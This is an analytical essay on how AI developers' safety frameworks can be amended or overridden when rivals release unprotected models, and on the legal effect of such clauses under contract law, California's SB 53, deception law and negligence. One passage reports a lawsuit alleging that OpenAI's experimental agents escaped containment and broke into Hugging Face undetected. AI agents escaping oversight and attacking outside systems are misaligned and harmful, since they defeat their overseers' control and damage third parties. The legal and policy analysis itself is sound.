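Anthropic dropped its duty to pause by rewriting its policy, without waiting for a rival to trigger the override clause. Every framework in METR's 2025 survey has an update provision, and some also let the company's leaders make the final decision in individual cases. A developer with either power may never need its narrow override clause, and the limits in that clause may then offer no protection.

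### Who can decide and who can amend

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework makes OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks." The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without it because the group has no power to "filibuster." The board may reverse leadership's decisions.

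Leadership can change the framework by the same procedure, after the group has reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year but may change it at other times, and Appendix B doesn't require it to give notice. A change can remove a whole area of risk, as in April 2025, when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm.

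The procedure is stricter for OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes, and material ones go to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must also publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of the update, so a change could be in force for a month before the public reads it.

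At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about a model's risks and its release. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application," so the company can narrow its promise through interpretation without amending the policy.

The same two people propose amendments to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. The Trust has less say over amendments than over some individual decisions. A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals needs the Trust's approval, but the board could delete that requirement after only consulting the Trust.

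None of these powers depends on an outside event.

| Power | Who holds it | Who can check it | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: final decision on a model | Leadership | The board, which may reverse it | Its reasoning for major deployments, possibly redacted |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | Leadership, after a recommendation | The board, which may reverse it | Nothing specified in Appendix B |
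| OpenAI: change to the Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department oversees the process | Two boards or their committees, for material changes | Material changes and reasons, within 30 days afterwards |
| Anthropic: final decision on a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the comparison with rivals plays a major role | Risk Reports every three to six months, possibly redacted |
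| Anthropic: change to the policy | The board | The Trust, which the board must consult | The new version and a list of changes, by the effective date |

Anthropic has used its amending power to narrow a commitment shortly before that commitment took effect. On May 14, 2025, it changed the security standard in its third tier of safeguards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it put that tier into effect for the first time. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the tier was meant to address, which may well be right. Under the footnote about rivals, it could have made the same reduction only if a rival had acted.

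An amendment can also redefine the trigger. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. A model now does not cross that part of the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Two of the three commitments in Appendix A apply only to models past the threshold, so a narrower definition makes them less likely to apply, whatever competitors do. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize," and a company should be able to fix a definition that captures the wrong thing. But the power to amend the definition gives Anthropic some control over a trigger that appears to depend mainly on other people.

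### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google and Meta have both revised their frameworks this year. Google DeepMind lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026 and plans to keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. Identifying a new risk is a reason to change the framework, but it is not an event outside Google's control, because Google does the identifying.

The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared on April 17. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement, partly because it raises the security standard to cover insiders and well-funded attackers. But it calls the new governance section "thin" and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

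Google has also made its commitments depend on rivals, but much more loosely than OpenAI has. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations in the field adopted similar ones. This did not require a rival to cross a threshold, or Google to confirm anything or stay ahead of anyone. With a condition that broad, a promisee has little to test a decision against, because some organization in the field will nearly always be doing less.

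Meta's framework accounted for competitors through its definitions. Under the first version, from February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could presumably conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it. Meta would then not need an override clause, because the strictest commitment would not apply.

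In April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new framework as more rigorous and cites the growing ability of Meta's models as the reason for it. A company can therefore use a general power of amendment to strengthen its commitments as well as weaken them, but the difficulty for a promisee is that the company chooses which to do.

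### The argument that the whole promise is illusory

Suppose an owner writes, "I will sell you my car if it rains tomorrow, and I may change this sentence whenever I like." The rain condition doesn't limit her, because if it starts to rain and she would rather keep the car, she can cross out the promise before the buyer arrives.

The hospital's contract could have the same defect. Suppose the developer promises to follow its safety framework, which requires level 3 safeguards unless a rival releases an unprotected model. The framework also lets the developer amend it at any time, so the developer could drop level 3 by publishing a new version. In the Restatement's terms, amending the promise away is a free alternative, and no event will remove it. The developer would still be free to do nothing, however strict the trigger in the rival-release clause.

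Courts have accepted this argument in disputes over employers' arbitration policies. In *In re Halliburton Co.* (2002), an employee argued that Halliburton's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could change or end its program. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the promise because an amendment could not affect a dispute the company already knew about, and the company had to give ten days' notice before ending the program. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), the federal appeals court for Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a handbook that the employer could revise without such limits. The employer could have waited for an employee to bring a claim and then withdrawn its own promise to arbitrate.

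Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to wait before an amendment takes effect, and neither policy rules out amendments that cover earlier conduct. Anthropic has to publish the change, but it can do so on the day the change takes effect. A court that followed the Texas cases might therefore treat a bare promise to comply with either framework as illusory. The court could avoid that result by assuming that amendments apply only to future conduct, but the hospital would still have no assurance that the same commitments would apply the next day.

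### The argument from interpretation

Under section 203 of the Second Restatement, courts interpreting a promise or an agreement prefer a reading that gives every term a reasonable and effective meaning to one that leaves some term with no effect. They also give specific and exact terms more weight than general language. The drafters' reason for this second preference is that people tend to pay closer attention to what they are agreeing to when the language is specific.

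OpenAI's section 4.3 covers one specific situation, a rival's unprotected system, and requires OpenAI to assess the risk, acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. Appendix B is general, and if it let leadership lower safeguards at will by "accepting" the extra risk, leadership could ignore all three requirements and OpenAI would have had no reason to write them. Under section 203, a court should look for a reading that gives those requirements some effect.

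On one such reading, Appendix B settles who decides at OpenAI, but not what they may decide. Similarly, a company still owes its suppliers even if its finance director has the final say over which invoices get paid. The text fits this reading fairly well. OpenAI titled the appendix "Decision-making practices," and the remark about filibusters concerns the relationship between leadership and its advisers. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI invites employees to report "potential violations of this policy," which makes more sense if a final decision can violate it.

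The power to accept "residual risks" is harder to explain away, but it also has a narrower meaning. Residual risk is the risk left once safeguards are in place, and leadership may have to accept some of it because no safeguard is perfect. In its other framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, so a court could read the appendix in light of that undertaking. On that reading, leadership could accept the risk that remains after adequate safeguards but could not approve inadequate ones.

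In August 2026, OpenAI wrote more loosely that it had created the framework "to give us a guide" for tracking new capabilities and planning its response. A guide is easier to depart from than a promise. Even on the narrower reading, leadership decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Section 203 would keep OpenAI from ignoring the limits in section 4.3, but it can't make a vague standard like "sufficiently minimize" more exact.

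### Two employees and their handbooks

Disputes over employee handbooks are a good guide to how courts weigh a specific assurance against a general power. A company writes its handbook by itself and revises it when it wants to, as it does with a safety framework. New York's highest court reached opposite results in two handbook cases.

In *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill, Inc.* (1982), the specific term limited the general power. New York employers can ordinarily dismiss an employee with no fixed term at any time and for any reason. But Walton Weiner had signed a job application that made his employment subject to McGraw-Hill's handbook, which allowed dismissal "for just and sufficient cause only." His superiors had also told him to follow the handbook strictly when dismissing subordinates. McGraw-Hill fired him in 1977 for "lack of application," and the court allowed him to sue for breach of contract.

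The general power prevailed in *Lobosco v. New York Telephone Company/NYNEX* (2001). The company's code of conduct required employees to report misconduct and promised to protect them from reprisals. Lobosco claimed that the company had broken this promise by dismissing him in retaliation. But the company had also stated in its manual that the code was not a contract and that it could end anyone's employment at any time, with or without cause. The court held that an employee who relies on a promise in a manual "must also be held to reliance on the disclaimer."

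McGraw-Hill's power to dismiss came from the general law, so a specific written term could easily displace it. New York Telephone wrote its power into the same manual as the assurance, where any employee could read both. OpenAI's framework resembles New York Telephone's manual in this respect, since Appendix B is only a few pages after section 4.3. But Appendix B doesn't disclaim legal effect, and giving someone the final decision is less explicit than reserving a right to act "with or without cause." A court could reasonably side with the hospital on the final-decision power, though *Lobosco* makes that less certain than section 203 alone suggests.

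A court can read a general power into a promise even if the company never wrote one down, as the California court did for Pacific Bell in *Asmus*. The hospital's fixed term makes that less likely here.

### Why a power to amend is harder to limit

Section 203 gives a much weaker reason to limit the power to amend, because a court can give full effect to both section 4.3 and the updating clause by applying them at different times. Until OpenAI changes the framework, it must follow section 4.3 when it responds to a rival, and after that the new text applies.

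Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model in March. The developer wants to lower its level 3 safeguards, but its engineers conclude that this would meaningfully increase the overall risk, so it can't use the rival-release clause. In April, it deletes the risk condition from its framework, and in May it lowers the safeguards. The hospital would argue that the developer amended the framework in bad faith to escape a limit that had just become inconvenient. The developer would reply that it had an express right to amend, with no restriction on its reasons. As in the case over Tom Waits's recordings, a court might well enforce the express right if some other promise, such as access to the model, already supported the contract.

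The trigger still has a modest effect in this example. Because it was in the text, the developer had to amend the framework before lowering its safeguards, and the timing of the amendment is evidence of the developer's motive. At Anthropic, the same amendment would need the board's approval and would appear in the public list of changes. At OpenAI, leadership could approve it, but the board could reverse the decision.

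### A study of what OpenAI's framework allows

Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) take the broader view of leadership's powers in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They draw on affordance theory, which studies how the design of a thing shapes what people can do with it. They used a model that classifies designs by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. They applied the model to the April 2025 framework and compared the risks that OpenAI covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from AI.

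They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue, encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The first result is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to the most severe harms and handles others elsewhere. The label in the second result needs care because OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from this version. The finding presumably concerns models that fall below the High threshold but could still contribute to serious harm.

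The finding about the chief executive matters most for the override clause. It correctly describes who can approve a release, subject to the board's power to reverse the decision. If the chief executive approved a High model with poor safeguards, nobody on the Safety Advisory Group could stop the release. But the study doesn't establish that such a release would comply with the framework. Sorting provisions by what they allow or demand can't determine which one a court would follow when two conflict. A court would decide that using rules such as section 203 and the duty of good faith.

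"Guarantee" is also a stricter standard than contract law applies. A firm promise gives the promisee a claim if the promisor fails to perform, but it doesn't guarantee performance. The study's title could therefore be true of OpenAI's conduct even if the hospital had an enforceable contract. Whether the framework has legal effect outside a contract depends partly on statutes that require developers to follow their frameworks and regulate how they change them.

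### Fixing the version in a contract

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by naming a version of the framework in the contract, as in "The developer will follow its framework as published on January 1." Later amendments then don't become part of the contract, as they would if the developer promised to follow its framework "as updated from time to time."

Suppose the framework requires level 3 when the parties sign on January 1, and the developer publishes a new version on May 1 that requires only level 2. As before, level 3 is worth $10,000 a month to the hospital and level 2 is worth $6,000. If the contract fixes the January version, the developer owes $120,000 worth of protection over the year. If updates apply immediately, it owes four months of level 3 and eight of level 2, worth $88,000. If updates apply only after a month's notice, the total is $92,000.

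The difference between $88,000 and $92,000 is small, but the notice period also makes the developer's promise count as consideration, as it did for the unconditioned override. The contract should also state that a final decision by the developer's leadership does not excuse a breach.

A developer could fairly object that a fixed version would lock in methods that may soon be out of date. The parties could let the developer replace particular safeguards as long as the overall protection doesn't fall. Anthropic's policy similarly allows the details of its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons to change but commits the company to keeping them "equally or more robust." The board could amend that commitment like any other sentence in the policy, but a developer that made it in the hospital's contract would need the hospital's consent to change it.

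## Legal effect without a contract: disclosure statutes, deception and negligence

A hospital that pays a developer for safeguards can require the developer to get its consent before weakening them. A clinic that has never dealt with the developer can't, even though criminals might use the developer's model to attack the clinic's computers. The clinic has to rely on laws that apply whether or not anyone gave consideration, such as statutes on safety frameworks and the law of deception and negligence.

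### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers," companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it involves certain dangers, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

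The framework has to cover ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds and its safeguards, but the company decides what the safeguards are. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, considers this a low standard. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it, and that it may change the plan as needed.

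A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

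The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good-faith statements. A developer that saved $5 million by dropping a safeguard could therefore pay the maximum for one violation and still be $4 million better off. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the clinic can't collect it.

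### Using a trigger and changing the framework

Suppose a developer's SB 53 framework requires level 3 safeguards but allows level 2 if a rival releases a similar model without comparable protection. Dropping to level 2 after such a release complies with the framework, but doing so without one violates the framework and therefore the statute. The developer could avoid the violation by amending the framework first, but it would then have to publish its reasons.

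If the same document contained an unconditional override, there would be no violation, because a developer that may lower its safeguards at any time still complies with its framework when it does so.

| Override clause in the framework | What the developer does | Does it comply with its framework? | Must it publish a justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger | Drops to level 2 after a rival's release | Yes | Probably not |
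| Outside trigger | Drops to level 2 without a rival's release | No | Publishing one would not cure the violation |
| Outside trigger | Amends the framework, then drops to level 2 without a rival's release | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Unconditioned | Drops to level 2 | Yes | Probably not |

So an outside trigger has legal effect under SB 53, because it turns an otherwise lawful reduction into a violation unless the event has happened or the developer has openly changed its rules. The trigger also helps employees who want to report a violation. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. An engineer who knows that level 3 is off and that no rival has released anything can make a much more definite report than one who thinks the company used its discretion badly.

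The "probably not" in the table is open to argument. The attorney general could say that a developer modifies its framework when it uses a clause that changes what the framework requires, even if the words stay the same. This argument is weaker if the framework sets out both levels and says when each applies, because a reader can work out the current rule from what rivals have done. It is stronger if the framework says only that the developer may "adjust" its requirements, because readers can then no longer learn the requirements from the published text. The California Legislature also required frameworks to describe "any criteria that trigger updates," which suggests that a company may have to publish an update even if it named the triggering event in advance.

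The attorney general might also attack the unconditioned override directly. A framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards based on its risk assessments, and a document that lets the developer ignore those assessments arguably doesn't do that. Failing to publish a compliant document is a separate violation, and courts must construe the act liberally. But the act sets no minimum level of protection, so a court might well accept a framework that describes a careful process and reserves the final choice to management.

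The 30-day period, like OpenAI's own update procedure, appears to let a developer operate for weeks under rules the public can't see. But it doesn't allow the developer to tell a customer during those weeks that it still follows the published version.

### A condition that OpenAI said was already there

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

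OpenAI replied that it needed them only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had put this reading in the safety report released with the model because, it said, the framework's wording was "ambiguous." OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked such autonomy. But Nolan reports that the company also acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were not ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

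The dispute concerned a condition about OpenAI's own model, but a similar dispute could arise over a condition about rivals. A developer that reads an unwritten condition into its framework can call this a clarification, which the statute does not require it to justify, while its critics call it an unpublished amendment. Writing the condition down beforehand would have prevented that part of the argument, but it would not have settled whether the model had long-range autonomy. A written trigger about "comparable safeguards" would similarly leave open whether the safeguards were comparable.

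### Whether the compliance documents contain the trigger

OpenAI's rival-release clause is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has since designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework SB 53 requires, and that document has no such clause.

A lawyer could argue that the governance framework incorporates the clause by reference, because OpenAI presents the two frameworks as complementary and the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. But the two are probably better read as separate, because OpenAI states that the governance framework "is our Frontier AI Framework" for California and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering, among other things, practices that go beyond what the law requires.

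On that reading, OpenAI would not violate the duty to follow its SB 53 framework merely by lowering a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework before any rival had acted. But a rival's release would not excuse OpenAI from following the SB 53 framework either, because its commitment there not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk makes no exception for what competitors do. Competitors could still influence whether OpenAI judges the risk unacceptable, because its sources for risk assessments include market analyses and "insights from other deployed models."

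SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if people can already get substantially the same information from "a source other than a foundation model." Such a source could be a library book that explains how to make a poison, but not a rival's general-purpose chatbot, since those run on foundation models. A developer therefore can't argue that a danger falls outside SB 53 because a rival's model already provides the same instructions. It may still decide that the danger calls for weaker safeguards, as the statute leaves that choice to the developer.

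Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. In a footnote to the Responsible Scaling Policy, it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks." Its commitments about competitors are in an appendix to the voluntary policy, so the duty to follow an SB 53 framework would cover them only if Anthropic had repeated or incorporated them in its compliance framework.

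The ban on misleading statements is wider because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so neither company can avoid it by moving a promise about rivals out of its compliance framework. If OpenAI publicly announced that it had rigorously confirmed a rival's release when it had not, the attorney general could rely on the ban even though the clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

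The exception for honest mistakes requires both good faith and reasonableness. Under a contract that required only an honest finding, the developer that carelessly misread its tests of a rival's model but believed the results could probably lower the hospital's safeguards. If it then told the public that the rival's model was unprotected, believing the statement would not be enough for the exception to apply.

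### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A trigger should therefore matter in much the same way as in California, if the developer includes it in the document it designates for New York.

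The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if they judge that its risks meet those criteria. A rival's release would allow a signatory to go ahead only if it led the signatory to judge the risks acceptable.

In California, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the SB 53 framework itself, but in Europe it is a public summary of a fuller document, which signatories give to the European Commission's AI Office. The full document may therefore mention rivals even though the summary doesn't. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't adhered to the code, it has committed to drawing up and carrying out a remediation plan, which is a more immediate response than a fine but gives the clinic nothing.

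### Statements that can turn out to be false

Deception law protects people who rely on what a company tells them, whether or not they have bargained for it. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to prove that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer announces, "We will lower level 3 safeguards only if a rival releases a similar model without them." In June it lowers them, though no rival has released such a model. Anybody can compare the statement with what happened. If the developer had instead announced, "We choose the safeguards that we consider appropriate," the June reduction would be consistent with the statement unless the developer didn't really consider it appropriate. A plaintiff would usually need internal documents to prove that, and often it wouldn't be true.

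Breaking the first statement doesn't prove that it was false when the developer made it, because the developer may have meant it and later changed its mind. Breaking a sincere promise is not fraud. A plaintiff could get around this with evidence that the developer never intended to wait for a rival, such as a January budget that already had level 3 ending in June. The plaintiff would not need evidence of intention if the developer left the statement on its website after June, because it was then misdescribing its current practice to everyone who read it.

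A right to amend a policy doesn't necessarily protect a company from a deception claim. In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without their consent. It rented the information out anyway, then revised its privacy policy to allow this and applied the revision to information it had already collected. The commission treated the original promise as false and the retroactive change as unfair. Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the theory. By analogy, if a developer lowers its safeguards in June and amends its framework in July, the amendment does not make its June statement true.

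The warning that a policy may change still has some effect, because it tells readers not to count on the policy forever. But most readers would probably take it to mean that the developer will announce changes, not that it may quietly depart from the current text. A bigger obstacle for a plaintiff is that OpenAI describes what it may do after a rival's release without stating that this is the only way it would ever lower a safeguard, and it reserves other powers elsewhere. The plaintiff would have to show that the public reasonably understood the clause as exclusive.

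Unfortunately, a developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments," so a plaintiff would struggle to claim that Anthropic had presented them as binding. SB 53 limits this strategy somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but a lawyer drafting one still has good reason to write "may" rather than "only if."

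### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and its caption doesn't cite SB 53.

The suit also doesn't appear to rely on the Preparedness Framework. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" but doesn't name the framework, and a summary of the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) mentions neither the framework nor SB 53. The alleged deception concerns more concrete assurances. Bonta says OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain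 them, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

These statements describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so Bonta doesn't need to prove that it broke a promise about the future or show how much protection "sufficiently minimize" requires. That may be one reason he would choose them over the framework. SB 53 would not have prevented him from using both, since the act leaves remedies under other laws intact.

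The available penalties may be another reason. According to Vinyas, Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each OpenAI entity for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, plus profits and an order to change the company's practices. If a court counted each of 1,000 misled customers as a violation, one entity would owe $2.5 million, more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The rival-release clause could still become relevant through OpenAI's defense. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's objection that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major lab has identified. If OpenAI also argued that it had matched its safeguards to its competitors', Bonta could reply that it had told the public it would make such an adjustment by confirming a rival's conduct and acknowledging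 the change. There is no sign that OpenAI did either.

A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed a broader suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In their introduction, the groups rely on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argue that none has a realistic plan to prevent further harm. Suing the companies together weakens the usual reason for an outside trigger, because a developer that fears losing ground by being careful alone has less to fear from an order that also binds its main rivals. Developers outside the suit would still be free to compete.

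### A developer's own rules as evidence of care

Some suits against AI companies also claim negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, combines negligence with deceptive practices, strict liability and other claims. To win in negligence, an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. The law is unsettled on how far AI developers owe such a duty to strangers whom other people harm with a model.

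US courts commonly let a jury consider the defendant's own safety rules when deciding what reasonable care required. A leading California case is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision between a car and a police car answering an emergency call. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's training bulletins on emergency driving. An employer's rules reflect an informed judgment that a precaution is practical and won't defeat the purpose of the work. But breaking them is not automatically negligent, because an employer may ask its staff to be more careful than the law requires.

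Suppose two developers each require level 3 unless a rival releases a similar unprotected model. The first drops to level 2 after such a release, and the second does so without one. Criminals then use each developer's model to attack a clinic, which loses $200,000. In both cases, level 3 would have blocked the criminals' requests.

The clinic attacked with the second developer's model can show the jury a rule the developer wrote and broke. The rule is good evidence that the developer knew about the danger and thought it could afford level 3 in these circumstances. The first developer followed its rule, which is some evidence of care, but the clinic may argue that the rule itself was careless. A developer with an unconditioned override has no such rule to break, so the clinic would need experts and other companies' practices to show what reasonable care required. The override doesn't protect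 the developer beyond that, because the clinic never agreed to it.

SB 53 could strengthen the case against the second developer. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute harms someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. If the rule is in the developer's SB 53 framework, breaking it violates the statute. But a $200,000 attack falls far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe, so a court might find that the Legislature meant to prevent other harms. The presumption seems more likely to apply after an incident with hundreds of victims.

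Some courts are warier of internal rules. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court refused to hold the opera house liable to a woman injured when another patron fell on her in the darkened theatre, although she pointed to its internal rules on ushers. In New York, a company's breach of its own rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. One reason for this limit is that companies would otherwise face less legal risk if they had no rules. The second developer could likewise argue that level 3 was a voluntary measure beyond reasonable care, but its public statement that it needed level 3 to keep the risk acceptable weakens that argument.

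### A rival's carelessness and *The T.J. Hooper*

The first developer might argue that it acted reasonably because its rival had released a model with no protection. The usual answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 sailed into a storm, and two of the barges sank. With working radio receivers, the tugs would have picked up weather warnings and could have sheltered. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

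The developer's position is weaker than the tug owners' because the developer relies on one rival's conduct rather than a general practice. Its rule lets it lower its safeguards when the rival does, but it chose that rule without giving the clinic a say. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out also resembles the tug owners' argument, although Bonta's claims are for nuisance and unfair competition.

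The rival's release may still help the developer by making causation harder to prove. In negligence, the clinic must show that level 3 would probably have prevented the harm. That will be hard if 95 of every 100 attackers would have turned to the rival's model after a refusal. The clinic would need evidence about these particular criminals, for instance that they had tried the rival's model and failed. The second developer can't argue that its attackers would have switched, since they had no unprotected model to turn to.

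This defense depends on the release having happened, not on the trigger clause, so a developer whose override has no conditions could use it equally well. It doesn't apply if the developer's own model attacked the clinic without anyone asking it to.

Rivals' conduct can count against a developer too. Hand noted that one tug line had equipped its boats with radios, which showed that owners could reasonably do so. If nine of ten developers run a cheap filter that refuses the criminals' requests and the tenth doesn't, a jury will probably give more weight to the nine when judging reasonable care, even if the tenth's release is the event named in the developer's framework.
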